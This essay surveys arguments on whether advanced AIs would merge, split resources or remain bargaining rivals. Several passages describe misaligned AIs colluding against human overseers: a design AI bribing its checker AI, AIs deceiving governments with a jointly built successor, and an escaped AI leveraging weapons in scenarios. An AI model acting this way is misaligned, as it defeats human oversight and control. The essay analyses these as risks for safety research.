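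A treaty that divided the universe would also prevent the war, but Alexander thought a merger would be more attractive, partly because some resources may be better for making paperclips and others for thumbtacks. Suppose there are 100 regions, half of which can each produce three paperclips or one thumbtack, while the other half can each produce one paperclip or three thumbtacks. If two equally strong AIs each take half the regions of each type and don't trade, each makes 100 of its favourite item. A merged successor could use every region for the item that region produces best and make 150 of each. Trade could also reach 150, but the AIs would have to spend resources on bargaining and enforcement, as Dai had argued ten years earlier.

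Alexander's other reason is that a merged AI would present a united front to any third party. Similarly, companies often merge to become big enough to beat a competitor.

In such a deal, each AI's disagreement point is what it expects to get from a war, so a more dangerous AI gets better terms. If the paperclip AI had a weapon that could destroy half of what the thumbtack AI values, the successor would make more paperclips. This seems to reward AIs for building weapons. Supporters of merging reply that the AIs would predict the arms race, including the resources it would use up, and agree to its likely result without building the weapons. That could work for AIs that are already in contact and trust the same predictions. Before then, an AI could still improve its eventual share by arming.

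### Dai's case for cheap coordination

In 2019 Dai argued more broadly that AIs will probably coordinate with one another more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, and gave merging as one example of how they might do it. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the ideal version, in which the AIs read each other's code, negotiate and adopt a shared utility function. It argues that things probably won't go quite like this, partly because an AI's values may not fit into an explicit utility function.

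One reader suggested that the main obstacle to cooperation among humans is bargaining, and that wars happen only when the two sides disagree about who would win. Dai thought that enforcement was usually the bigger problem. Suppose everyone knows that country A would have a 90% chance of conquering country B, and that a war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine of the ten numbers. But if nobody can enforce the result, A will attack anyway after losing the roll. B's chance of losing its independence then rises to 99%, because A has a 90% chance of winning the roll and, if it loses, a 90% chance of winning the war. Paying B to accept a peaceful takeover has the same problem, because A could then confiscate the payment.

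Joint construction would deal with both problems. The AIs could build the result of the die roll into the successor, and once A had transferred its forces, it would have nothing left to attack with. This is perhaps the best argument for merging over an ordinary treaty, because a merger would not depend on the parties keeping their promises after their interests had changed.

Dai also expected competition to favour AIs that coordinate well. Designers will be able to explore a much wider range of minds than biological evolution did, and some of those minds will coordinate far better than humans do. Another reader objected that evolution often favours organisms that benefit from cooperation without contributing their share. Dai replied that the argument was about cooperation with a mechanism to make it mutual. Whether competition would produce merging AIs therefore depends on whether such a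 mechanism can work.

### Laws and human correction

Dai thought that such easy coordination among AIs would have two consequences for people trying to make advanced AI safe. The first concerns a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that humans should care less about what robots value than about whether they obey the law. Hanson compared humanity's future to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. If robots use the same laws to keep the peace among themselves, he argued, humans could live comfortably under the robots' legal system.

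Dai answered that AIs able to merge their utility functions would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone to keep the laws that protect humans. Efforts to preserve today's legal institutions for an age of AI would then probably be futile. One reader compared this to the colonial era, when European powers constantly fought one another but divided up Africa more or less peacefully. A people facing colonization would have been disastrously wrong to expect the rules Europeans used among themselves to protect them. The comparison supports Dai's worry that humans would be left out, but not the prediction that AIs would merge, because the European powers remained separate states.

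The second consequence concerns corrigible AIs, which let humans shut them down or change how they work. Suppose a corrigible AI proposes a merger to an AI that no human can correct. If humans could correct the merged AI, they could later remove the second AI's goals from it, so the second AI would have good reason to refuse. If they could not, the corrigible AI would have helped end human control over its resources. Two corrigible AIs might have a similar problem if they answered to different people, because each group of overseers would want the final say.

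Dai therefore argued that a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. Otherwise, developers who kept their AIs under human control might lose to those who did not. The size of this risk depends on how much an AI gains from merging. A corrigible AI that could trade under enforceable contracts might be at only a small disadvantage, while one that faced a large coalition of merged AIs could be at a severe disadvantage.

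### Superintelligences that act as one

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines humanity sharing a world with 20 superintelligences that have different utility functions. He argues that the superintelligences would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humans, who can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He adds that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent", even if humans try to play the agents against each other.

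In Yudkowsky's example, humans ask one AI to design tiny machines and another to check the designs for danger. Secretly, the designer wants staples and the checker wants paperclips. The designer could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve a dangerous design. Alternatively, the designer could hide the code for a new superintelligence inside the design, written so the checker can see that the new AI would divide the universe between them.

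This example also includes a new AI that both sides trust, but its job is to divide the universe between two AIs with separate goals. The difference would hardly matter to humans who had relied on the checker, but it matters a great deal for predictions about compromise goals, because agents can act together against a third party without combining their goals.

The later supplements to Yudkowsky and Soares's book still emphasize collusion. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* compares humans who supervise AIs this way to a few children ruling a city of sociopaths. The children benefit while the sociopaths fight among themselves, and can reward anyone who reports a plot, but only until the sociopaths can seize the rewards. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* explains why humans could not join a deal between AIs. An AI might keep its word only to partners who can tell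 whether it will, much as a used-car dealer might be honest only with mechanics. Two superintelligences might be able to examine each other well enough to tell, but humans cannot yet examine an AI well enough to predict how it would behave as a superintelligence.

### The consensus AI in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined how a merger might look to the governments involved. The scenario follows a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. They wrote it by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, and gave it two endings, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one.

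In the race ending, the American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned, meaning that they have goals their developers did not intend. The AIs propose a jointly designed "consensus" successor. Officials believe that they are making a deal between the two countries and that the successor will serve both, but the AIs are making a deal with each other, and the successor inherits their distorted values. A compromise between two AIs would include human interests only to the extent that at least one of them cared about those interests or had to make concessions to humans.

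AI 2027 is a scenario, not evidence that AIs would merge, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say that much of it is guesswork. It isn't independent support for the values handshake, since Alexander co-wrote it. It is mainly useful for showing that the procedure could take place in full view of governments, with their approval, if officials can't check the successor's goals for themselves.

### Whether gradual progress would prevent a merger

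The researcher Matthew Barnett has objected that the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree. Present AIs cannot merge with one another, and Barnett expects their ability to coordinate to improve gradually, not automatically with greater intelligence. Different AIs will also probably differ in this ability. In Barnett's view, humans will probably hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating and still very far from perfect. A flawlessly united group of AIs would therefore not arise while humans were in charge.

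Barnett also disagrees with Dai about law, arguing that systems of law, compromise and trade tend to emerge among agents with different values and unequal power, because even a powerful agent often does better by working within them than by going to war. Agents that can coordinate especially well among themselves don't necessarily have a reason to overthrow the system.

The reply to Barnett is that AIs could get better at coordinating gradually and still end up acting as one agent, and that the limits of present AIs are weak evidence of what later ones will be able to do. Barnett answered that a gradual process would at least be visible. As power became concentrated among AIs, people would probably notice the harm before it became extreme, and they could pull back if it grew too great.

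The reply successfully defends Dai's long-run prediction, which never depended on a sudden change. Barnett's objection is more persuasive about the period before a merger, when humans could still change course. But it depends on their recognising the warning signs and being willing to act on them, and in *AI 2027*, officials see the merger coming and welcome it.

The programming-language contest that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 arranged may be the closest that experiments with present agents have come to a merger. But the losers transferred control to an existing agent that kept its original goal, rather than building a new agent to serve all their goals.

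## The view that AIs would divide resources and keep their own goals

Two AIs could also avoid a war by dividing whatever they would have fought over. Each would take a share of the computing power, energy or territory and use it for its own goal. The AIs would only need to agree on who owns what, so they would not have to build a successor with a compromise utility. A shared law might keep each within its share, or they might set up an AI or other mechanism to enforce the division.

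### Shares that follow power

Tomasik argues that each side's share would roughly match its chance of winning if the sides fought for everything. That chance depends on money, technology and political support, and on how much each side can still grow. A side that expects to grow may hold out for a better offer, as startup founders sometimes do, though it may regret this. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 it was worth less than that.

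Giving the stronger side more conflicts with the common intuition that everyone deserves an equal say. Tomasik thinks this is unavoidable, because a side that expected more from fighting would refuse an equal split. In his example, ecologists have an 80% chance of winning total control over animal welfarists, so without a deal the ecologists expect 80 points and the welfarists expect 20. Tomasik applies Nash's rule to one possible set of trade-offs and gets about 88 points for the ecologists and 34 for the welfarists. The ecologists still end up far ahead, although the welfarists gain more from the deal.

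A side can also increase its share by offering something the other side values. Suppose a paperclip-making AI is twice as powerful as a staple-making one, so that two-thirds of all resources would go to paperclips. If staples could be designed with room for paperclips inside, the staple AI could offer to put paperclips in its staples in return for more than a third of the resources. Both AIs could benefit, and the staple AI would get a larger share without becoming better at fighting.

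### Trading after the split

Unless the parties trade, a proportional split wastes resources that suit one goal better than the other, as in Alexander's example of paperclips and thumbtacks. In one of Tomasik's examples, paperclip makers need planets for their iron and carbon, while a rival group needs stars to power simulations of happy lives.

Suppose there are 90 planets and 90 stars. The paperclip AI values each planet at 3 and each star at 1, while the simulation AI values each planet at 1 and each star at 3. The paperclip AI is twice as likely to win a war, so it gets two-thirds of each.

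| Arrangement | Paperclip AI owns | Simulation AI owns | Value to paperclip AI | Value to simulation AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split without trade | 60 planets, 60 stars | 30 planets, 30 stars | 240 | 120 |
| Trade at one star per planet | 90 planets, 30 stars | 60 stars | 300 | 180 |
| Trade under Nash's rule | 90 planets, 10 stars | 80 stars | 280 | 240 |

Without trade, each AI gets what it would expect from a war that destroyed nothing. For example, the paperclip AI would have a two-thirds chance of owning everything, and it values everything at 360, so its share is worth 240. Trade helps because the paperclip AI values the simulation AI's 30 planets more than the simulation AI does. The simulation AI would exchange them for anything over 10 stars, and the paperclip AI would give up as many as all 60 of its stars. Under Nash's rule, the paperclip AI gives 50 stars for the planets.

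A merged successor could not improve on either trade for both AIs at once, because it would have the same planets and stars, and giving one AI more would mean giving the other less. Dividing resources can therefore do as well as merging when each resource serves only one goal at a time and the parties can trade freely.

Dividing resources can even be safer than building a successor that pursues a weighted mix of both goals. In this example, the weights that match Nash's rule are 75% for the paperclip AI's goal and 25% for the simulation AI's. A successor with those weights would score every division of the stars equally, so it might give them all to one side. Property rights would preserve the split that the AIs had negotiated.

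The main disadvantage is that bargaining and enforcement use up resources, which was Dai's original reason for preferring a merger. They could use up a lot across large distances, since an AI in one galaxy would struggle to check what another was doing elsewhere. Tomasik suggests that the parties could instead agree on one mix of goals and send it everywhere, so that none of them could cheat by settling more territory than it was due. But that would be much closer to a merger, because every colony would serve the same compromise.

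### When one plan can serve both goals

Merging has a clearer advantage when the same resources can serve two goals at once. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill discuss such cases in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different moral views could share a very good future. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. They could split their resources and build one blissful society and one wise one, but if they pooled everything, they might build a single society that was both, which could be almost ideal for each group.

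Separate owners could sign a contract to build that society together. They would formally keep their own goals but run a joint project much as a merged successor would. Caspar Oesterheld goes further in a paper on cooperation between civilisations in different parts of a multiverse. He argues that the civilisations would get the full gains from trade only if they all maximised the same weighted sum of their utility functions. Each could do this with its own resources, so dividing resources doesn't always mean keeping separate goals.

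Whether such joint projects exist depends on the goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect few of them between parties with linear utilities, because the most efficient way to pursue each goal is probably very specific. Having similar goals may not help. Two people who worship different gods both care about worship, but no single act of worship would satisfy both. Either might find it easier to make a deal with an environmentalist than with the other.

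AIs may be less able than humans to gain from trade. Millidge points out in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) that humans care about many things at different times, whereas an AI obsessed with paperclips and another obsessed with staplers would have much less to trade. They could still gain if they needed different materials, as in the example of planets and stars. If they needed the same materials and their utility were linear in resources, they would have reason to make a deal only to avoid losses from fighting, since a guaranteed share would be worth no more to them than a gamble with the same expected share.

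### Hanson's case for law over values

Robin Hanson's comparison with choosing a country to retire in applies to a time when robots far surpass humans. His *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) also considers an earlier period when humans still have useful skills. He argues that people should then want robots to be as capable as possible, provided they obey the law, just as a country benefits from able, law-abiding immigrants. If robots get what they want mainly through voluntary trade, he says, it shouldn't matter much what that is.

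Hanson defended this view in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that powerful AIs with the wrong values would lead to disaster. Hanson argued that humans already use contracts, laws and treaties to live peacefully with people very unlike themselves. These methods require a language both sides can translate and some idea of how the other side will behave, but not shared values.

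Hanson accepted that robots might become rich enough to outbid humans for scarce goods, such as houses with sea views. But the problem would be worse if robots had human tastes, since robots that preferred mountains would not bid for houses on the coast. War and theft would still be dangers, and he thought the best protection was to get better at making commitments and monitoring important actions.

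One reader of the first essay replied that fair markets had existed only where powerful people couldn't cheat, so the law would also have to stop anyone from gaining central control. This is a serious difficulty for Hanson's proposal, because a law can protect the weaker party only if the stronger party can't ignore it or has good reason not to.

The researcher Katja Grace, in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, agreed with Hanson about the importance of law, but her reason was that people can't easily tell what a more intelligent agent values, and can usually tell more easily whether it has followed a rule. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gives its workers toilet breaks, but could hardly work out whether its policy on breaks was the best one according to the public's values. She still thought that shared values would be much better in principle,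 because an economy aimed above all at pleasing someone would do far more for that person than one that merely traded with them.

AIs that could judge each other only by behaviour would have reason to divide resources rather than merge, because they could more easily see whether a rival had crossed a border than whether a successor truly cared about both its parents' goals. Dai would answer that the parents could inspect the successor while building it, so they wouldn't have to infer its goals from its behaviour.

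### Three AIs and an enforcer

Steven Veld imagined a division of the universe in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026), a variation on *AI 2027* with a closer race between American companies. Three AIs negotiate the final deal. Two are misaligned: Agent-4, which has escaped from the American company that built it, and Deep-2, China's leading AI. The third, Elara-3, is aligned and works for the United States.

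Agent-4 and Deep-2 are already allies by then, with no enforcer to hold them together. Each would like to cooperate while it is useful and then seize power for itself, but neither is ever strong enough to do so. Each would probably end up powerless against the United States without the other, so both continue to have a reason to keep their side of the bargain.

By December 2027, the two allies control large stocks of conventional and biological weapons. But in late November they estimated that they had only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and the United States has since narrowly regained the lead in the AI race, with far more computing power to extend it. They therefore offer Elara-3 a deal. Elara-3 can do what it likes with Earth, which they care little about, and the three AIs will divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% to manage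 for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

The two allies get 75% of space despite having only a 10% chance of winning a war. Veld attributes this to Elara-3's wish to avoid the deaths that a war would cause and its preference for a smaller, certain share over a gamble. If war offered Elara-3 a 90% chance of victory without any damage, it would accept the deal only if it valued Earth and a quarter of space at least nine-tenths as much as the entire universe. This could be reasonable for an AI that represents humans, who might run out of uses for new galaxies long before they had settled a quarter of them. The expected damage from a war makes the deal even easier to accept.

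Mutual dependence can't secure this larger deal, because the balance of power might soon change. Elara-3 could become strong enough to defeat the other two easily or, less probably, they might develop a decisive weapon first. Either side would then have good reason to break its promise. The AIs therefore design an enforcer called Consensus-1, which will run on most of the world's AI chips. It needs new chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them will take nearly a year.

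Until the chips are ready, governments enforce a public arms-control treaty by cruder methods. They shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, and search for secret data centres and weapons laboratories. These methods do severe economic damage, so the AIs don't want to rely on them for long.

Consensus-1's goal is to uphold the treaty and the division of space, whereas the merged successor in the race ending of *AI 2027* pursues a weighted sum of its parents' goals. But upholding the division is still a new goal that comes from a bargain, and the three AIs have to trust a more powerful system to pursue it. They are fairly sure, but not certain, that they designed Consensus-1 correctly. Rules about ownership may be easier to specify than three complete sets of values, but a faulty enforcer could be as hard to stop as a faulty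 successor.

The scenario also shows how Hanson's approach could fail. Humans and AIs share an enforcer, much as he wanted them to share laws, but most governments don't know what it will enforce. The AIs tell the White House about the whole deal but tell other governments only about the arms treaty. Elara-3 later helps overthrow the Chinese government, which had accepted Consensus-1 without knowing that Deep-2 had bargained away its future.

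Veld considers it plausible that the deal would have collapsed, leading to a world war and an attempted takeover, and finds it hard to say which outcome is more likely. He wrote about the deal holding largely because that was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought the events a little too fast and too optimistic, but said similar things often happen in the project's simulation exercises. Veld also borrowed the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after an ending without it ran into problems. The scenario therefore usefully describes how an enforcer might work, but it is weak evidence that AIs would build one.

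### How threats could undo the gains

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a peaceful division of resources that could be very good for everyone. People with conventional ideas of a good life might get the Milky Way, while utilitarians who wanted to maximize happiness settled all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get almost everything it wanted. Even a small minority might do well by trading, for example by giving up nearby resources for a larger amount far away.

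Superintelligent AI could make such deals easier by drawing up unbreakable contracts and finding trades that people would miss. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says trade and compromise are the most likely way to reach a future close to the best possible one, though they are far from guaranteed to succeed.

Threats are one of the main reasons for doubt. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gave her some of his resources. Bob would lose resources if he gave in, and the animals would suffer if he refused and she carried out the threat. Either way, he would probably have preferred a world without Alice. An ordinary trade wouldn't have this effect, because he could turn it down and be no worse off.

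Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. This could happen if terrible things matter more than good things of the same size, or if they take fewer resources to produce. People with good values might also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

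Dividing resources may make this problem harder to solve, because each owner can do things within its own share that others hate. Tomasik compares suffering computer programs to pollution, and suggests that people who object could pay the owners to use painless methods instead. But an AI that expected such payments might plan to create suffering only so that someone would pay it to stop. An enforcer that protected only borders would allow this. To prevent it, the enforcer would have to judge what each owner did inside its borders and why.

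A merged successor would leave no separate owners to threaten each other, although threats made during the negotiations could still affect its weights. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether parties with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last. An enforcer could make the results of a threat permanent. In Veld's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 win most of space partly by threatening to use their weapons, and Consensus-1 then protects their claim to it.

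## The view that the agents would stay rivals and keep bargaining

Merging, like dividing resources, requires the AIs to reach a deal and keep it. A third view is that they would often fail to do so. Each AI would keep its own goal and resources, make whatever agreements suited it at the time, and reopen them when its position improved. The group might still act as if it had a common aim, but that aim would shift with the balance of power.

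Much of the case for this view comes from research on war, because states also have to make deals without a higher authority to enforce them.

### Why rational parties fight

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states ever fight, given that a war leaves less to divide. Suppose A has a 60% chance of beating B, and a war would inflict losses on each side worth a tenth of the prize. A expects 50% of the prize from fighting and B expects 30%, so both would prefer any split that gives A between 50% and 70% to a war. Fearon proved that such splits always exist if war inflicts losses on both sides and neither side enjoys taking risks. Incompatible goals therefore aren't enough to explain why two AIs would fight. An explanation also has to show what stops them from finding one of these splits or sticking to it.

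One explanation Fearon accepts is private information. Each side knows more about its own strength and determination than the other does, and it can gain by lying about them. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win, and a fight would do A damage worth 0.1 of the prize. The damage to B would be either 0.1 or 0.4, and A thinks both equally likely. A can demand 0.6, which B will accept in either case, or 0.9, which B will accept only if its damage would be 0.4. The larger demand gives A an even chance of getting 0.9 or a fight worth 0.4 to it. That averages 0.65, so A makes the larger demand and accepts a 50% risk of war. B could announce that a fight would do it little damage, but it would have reason to say so even if the damage would be high.

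An agent may also be unable to prove its strength without weakening itself. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. An AI that had found a flaw in a rival's security would have the same problem, because the rival would repair the flaw as soon as it saw the evidence.

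Supporters of merging reply that AIs could show each other their code, or give their secrets to a machine they had built together. One of Dai's readers doubted that intelligence would help much, since AIs may get better at deceiving as fast as they get better at detecting deception.

Even so, private information is probably not the best reason to expect lasting rivalry. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) points out that it explains long wars poorly, because after a few years of fighting both sides usually know each other's strength and tactics. AIs that dealt with each other constantly might learn about each other even faster.

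### When one side is about to become stronger

Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later have reason to break it. This can happen even if neither side has any secrets.

Suppose A and B share a resource that yields one unit in each of four periods. Either can start a fight at any time, and the winner takes everything from then on. Each side loses 0.2 units by fighting. B has a 50% chance of winning now, but A is about to gain far more computing power, so from the second period B's chance will be only 10%.

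Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 = 1.8 to B. If B keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole unit in the first period. From the second period, a fight would be worth only 0.1 × 3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to B, so A needs to offer B no more than 0.1 in total for the three remaining periods. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to B, which is less than 1.8, so B attacks.

A also expects 1.8 from the fight, so fighting wastes 0.4 between them. With binding terms, A could promise B all of the first unit and 0.3 of each later one. B would get 1.9 in total and A 2.1, so both would do better than by fighting. Without binding terms, B knows that A will cut B's remaining 0.9 to 0.1 as soon as A is strong enough. Fearon stresses that the declining side in such cases fears the peace it will have to accept, not a later attack.

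B couldn't rescue the deal by bargaining harder later. In the second period, A can get 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 by fighting and would never settle for less, which leaves B at most 0.5, or 1.5 in total. Powell uses this kind of reasoning to show that, in general, peace fails if the amount the rising side can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than a fight would waste. In the example, A's amount grows by 0.7, from 1.8 to 2.5, and a fight would waste 0.4.

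The speed of the change matters as well as its size. The table compares the sudden decline with a gradual one that leaves B just as weak by the end.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden decline: B's chance of winning | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Sudden decline: value to B of starting a fight | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Gradual decline: B's chance of winning | 50% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
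| Gradual decline: value to B of starting a fight | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Gradual decline: what A must give B to keep the peace | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the gradual case, A can always give B enough of the current unit to prevent a fight, so the two never fight. But they renegotiate in every period, and B's share falls from 80% to nothing. Most of the resource serves B's goal in the first period, so an estimate of the pair's common aim based on that period would be badly wrong by the fourth. Rivals who keep bargaining might often avoid war in this way without reaching a lasting compromise.

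Computing power is also hard to bargain over, because the agents want it and it makes whoever holds it stronger. Fearon describes how Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands in 1939, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The refusal contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. An AI might likewise refuse to give up a data centre because it expected a rival to use it to press for more.

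However, this problem may be milder for AIs than for states. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's, that the parties never fight over such a resource if each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. The danger is a concession that shifts the balance suddenly, such as the loss of a mountain pass. In Powell's own version, if a fight would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, the shift has to be at least 11 percentage points to make a fight certain. AIs could usually transfer computing power a few chips at a time, although handing over a chip factory might shift the balance suddenly.

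A large advantage from striking first can also rule out a stable peace. Suppose A and B each win 70% of the time if they attack first, and each loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. Each then needs at least 0.6 of the prize to prefer peace, and those shares add up to more than the whole prize. Fearon doubts that this has caused many wars by itself, since the European powers of 1914 had already lived in peace for years with the same weapons. AIs that could disable each other in seconds by hacking might be in a more dangerous position.

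*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to states racing to build superintelligence and treats commitment problems as the greater danger. These problems could be worse between AI agents if a new model or a large shipment of chips changed their relative strength within weeks.

Dai's merger procedure directly addresses the commitment problem, because neither parent agent would still exist to demand new terms. The rising side could also limit its own growth, and Fearon thinks it may have good reason to. In the four-period example, peace is possible as long as B's chance of winning never falls below a third. A would therefore gain by accepting a cap on its computing power, if B could be sure the cap would hold.

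The weakness of both answers is that they take time. If the successor were still half-built when A's new computing power arrived, A would have a strong reason to abandon the deal. The AIs in Veld's scenario faced a similar risk while they waited for their enforcer's chips. A merger can therefore solve a commitment problem that the parties see coming, but when power is shifting quickly and they need it most, it may be too slow.

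Powell notes that a state may prefer war if deterring an attack forever would be a greater burden than trying to remove the threat. AIs that had to guard against each other indefinitely would have the same reason to try to end their rivalry, which could lead them to merge or to fight.

### Racing to commit

An AI that could bind itself reliably would avoid the broken promises in these examples, but it could also bind itself to a threat or an unreasonable demand. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that agents who care only about consequences would want to make such commitments as early as possible. They give in to credible threats because the consequences are better than if the threat were carried out, and they make threats whenever they expect the other side to give in.

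The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other now has to swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

AIs could end up in this position without acting at the same moment. In Kokotajlo's account, whether they do depends on what each agent knows about the other when it commits. An AI might commit years before it meets a rival, and the rival might have done the same.

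Commitments can lead to conflict even when they aren't greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks bullying means demanding more than Nash's solution, and the other thinks it means demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war. In the earlier case where B's software could use at most half of the computing time, A might insist on its two-thirds under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B on its half under Nash's. They would then fight over a sixth of the computing time, even though both wanted only a fair deal.

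One objection is that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo replies that the AIs would benefit as a group from thinking longer before they commit, but each would benefit from committing sooner, so they might commit before they had thought it through. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo answers that people can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might be able to do so just by changing its code. He called his claims weakly held when he first published them, but a year later he described the problem as one of the most important to think about.

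The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, gives a simple version of the problem. Two AIs can each build a successor that will always demand 60% of some resource, and each needs time to check what the other has built. Both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's. They could instead promise to back down if their demands clashed. But each might fear that a rival who knew about this promise would exploit it by demanding more, so each might stick to the unconditional demand.

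Yudkowsky and others expect superintelligent AIs to avoid these traps by reasoning better about decisions. One proposed policy is to accept unfair demands just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. If an even split is fair and the other side demands 60%, an AI could accept slightly less often than five times in six. The demand would then yield slightly less than 50% on average, so a rival that knew about the policy would do better to ask for half.

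A reader made this objection in the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center published in April 2026. Its author, Anthony DiGiovanni, answered that the policy deters only rivals that expect it. A rival that guessed wrong might already have locked in its demand. This answer seems right for AIs that develop separately and meet late. The problem is less of a concern for AIs that can study each other before making any commitments, as merger proposals usually assume they can.

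### Making failed bargains less costly

The Center itself proposes using safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they began with. The agents keep their original demands but arrange for any clash between those demands to do less damage, so they don't need to agree on what is fair.

In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor. A will demand 50% of the successor's values whatever happens. B will demand 80% and trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device. They could avoid this without softening their demands if each added a clause that applies only if the other has a similar one. Under these clauses, if their demands clash, both will try to take over by ordinary means, without the device. A more ambitious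 version would replace the fight with a simulated war, but they would need some way to make the loser honour the result.

Another method is to adopt a surrogate goal. Suppose an AI fears threats against its archive of memories. It could build a successor that cares slightly more about a worthless statue than about the archive, and that gives in to threats against the statue as readily as it would have to threats against the archive. A blackmailer would then do better to threaten the statue. If the successor refused and the blackmailer carried out the threat, the archive would survive. The successor would have a goal that neither its parent nor any human developer started with, purely because of how its parent expected others to bargain.

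Safe Pareto improvements don't produce a compromise goal by themselves. In the doomsday example, A and B still fail to agree and still fight. These improvements fit quite well with lasting rivalry, because they make it less dangerous without ending it.

The AIs might also refuse to adopt these improvements. Each might worry that the other would make larger demands once failure became less harmful, much as people may drive less carefully when they have insurance. They could also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would start the bargaining problem again. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that agents would each choose to take part under certain conditions. One condition is that each agent can check how the other's program would have responded to different programs. The Center doesn't yet know how far the result depends on this condition.

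The Center thinks that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway. It worries mainly that early AIs or their developers will rule out these improvements by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with plenty of background material, but it describes this evidence as anecdotal. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, outside participants at a February workshop stressed the need to clarify the basic concepts and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour.

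### Groups whose members keep some power

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, suggested in 2025 that a group of agents could last without merging completely. He calls this coalitional agency and presents it as a rough sketch. His argument starts with the weights given to members' goals, which Harsanyi's theorem does not determine. If the group sets these weights using what members report about their goals, members can gain by misreporting. A lasting group therefore needs incentive-compatible rules, under which each member does best by being honest.

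The earlier square-root example, in which Nash's rule divides the computing time equally, shows how much an agent can gain by lying. If A falsely reports that each extra hour is worth as much to it as the last, the rule maximises x × √(1 − x), and A gets two-thirds of the time. If B tells the same lie, they return to an even split. But if both instead claim that they could secure 60% of the time without a deal, no split can give both that much, and the talks fail even though a good deal was available.

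Some rules do reward honesty. Suppose A and B bid for a slot on a computer cluster, and the higher bidder gets the slot but pays the lower bid. If the slot is worth 7 to A and B bids 4, A pays 4 and gains 3. A can't do better than bidding 7, because a higher bid could only make it overpay and a lower bid could only lose it a slot worth having. The payment can't go to the losing bidder, though, because B could then raise the price by bidding just under 7. A group that uses this rule therefore has to send the payment outside the group. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result in 1983. When a buyer and a seller keep their valuations private, generally no voluntary, self-financing procedure completes every trade that would benefit both.

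Ngo argues that members may reasonably accept some waste to keep some power. He compares a merger to a marriage in which each partner is responsible for some decisions. Their choices will sometimes be inconsistent, and in principle they would do better if one partner made every decision while giving full weight to the other's wishes. But the other partner would object, because someone with all the power would have little reason to keep doing so.

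A critic replied that such a coalition would be unstable, since the members might pick a leader at random and let it maximise its own utility. Ngo answered that this would waste too much. In the example of planets and stars, picking a leader at two-to-one odds would be worth only as much to each AI as the split without trade, so both would lose all the gains from trade.

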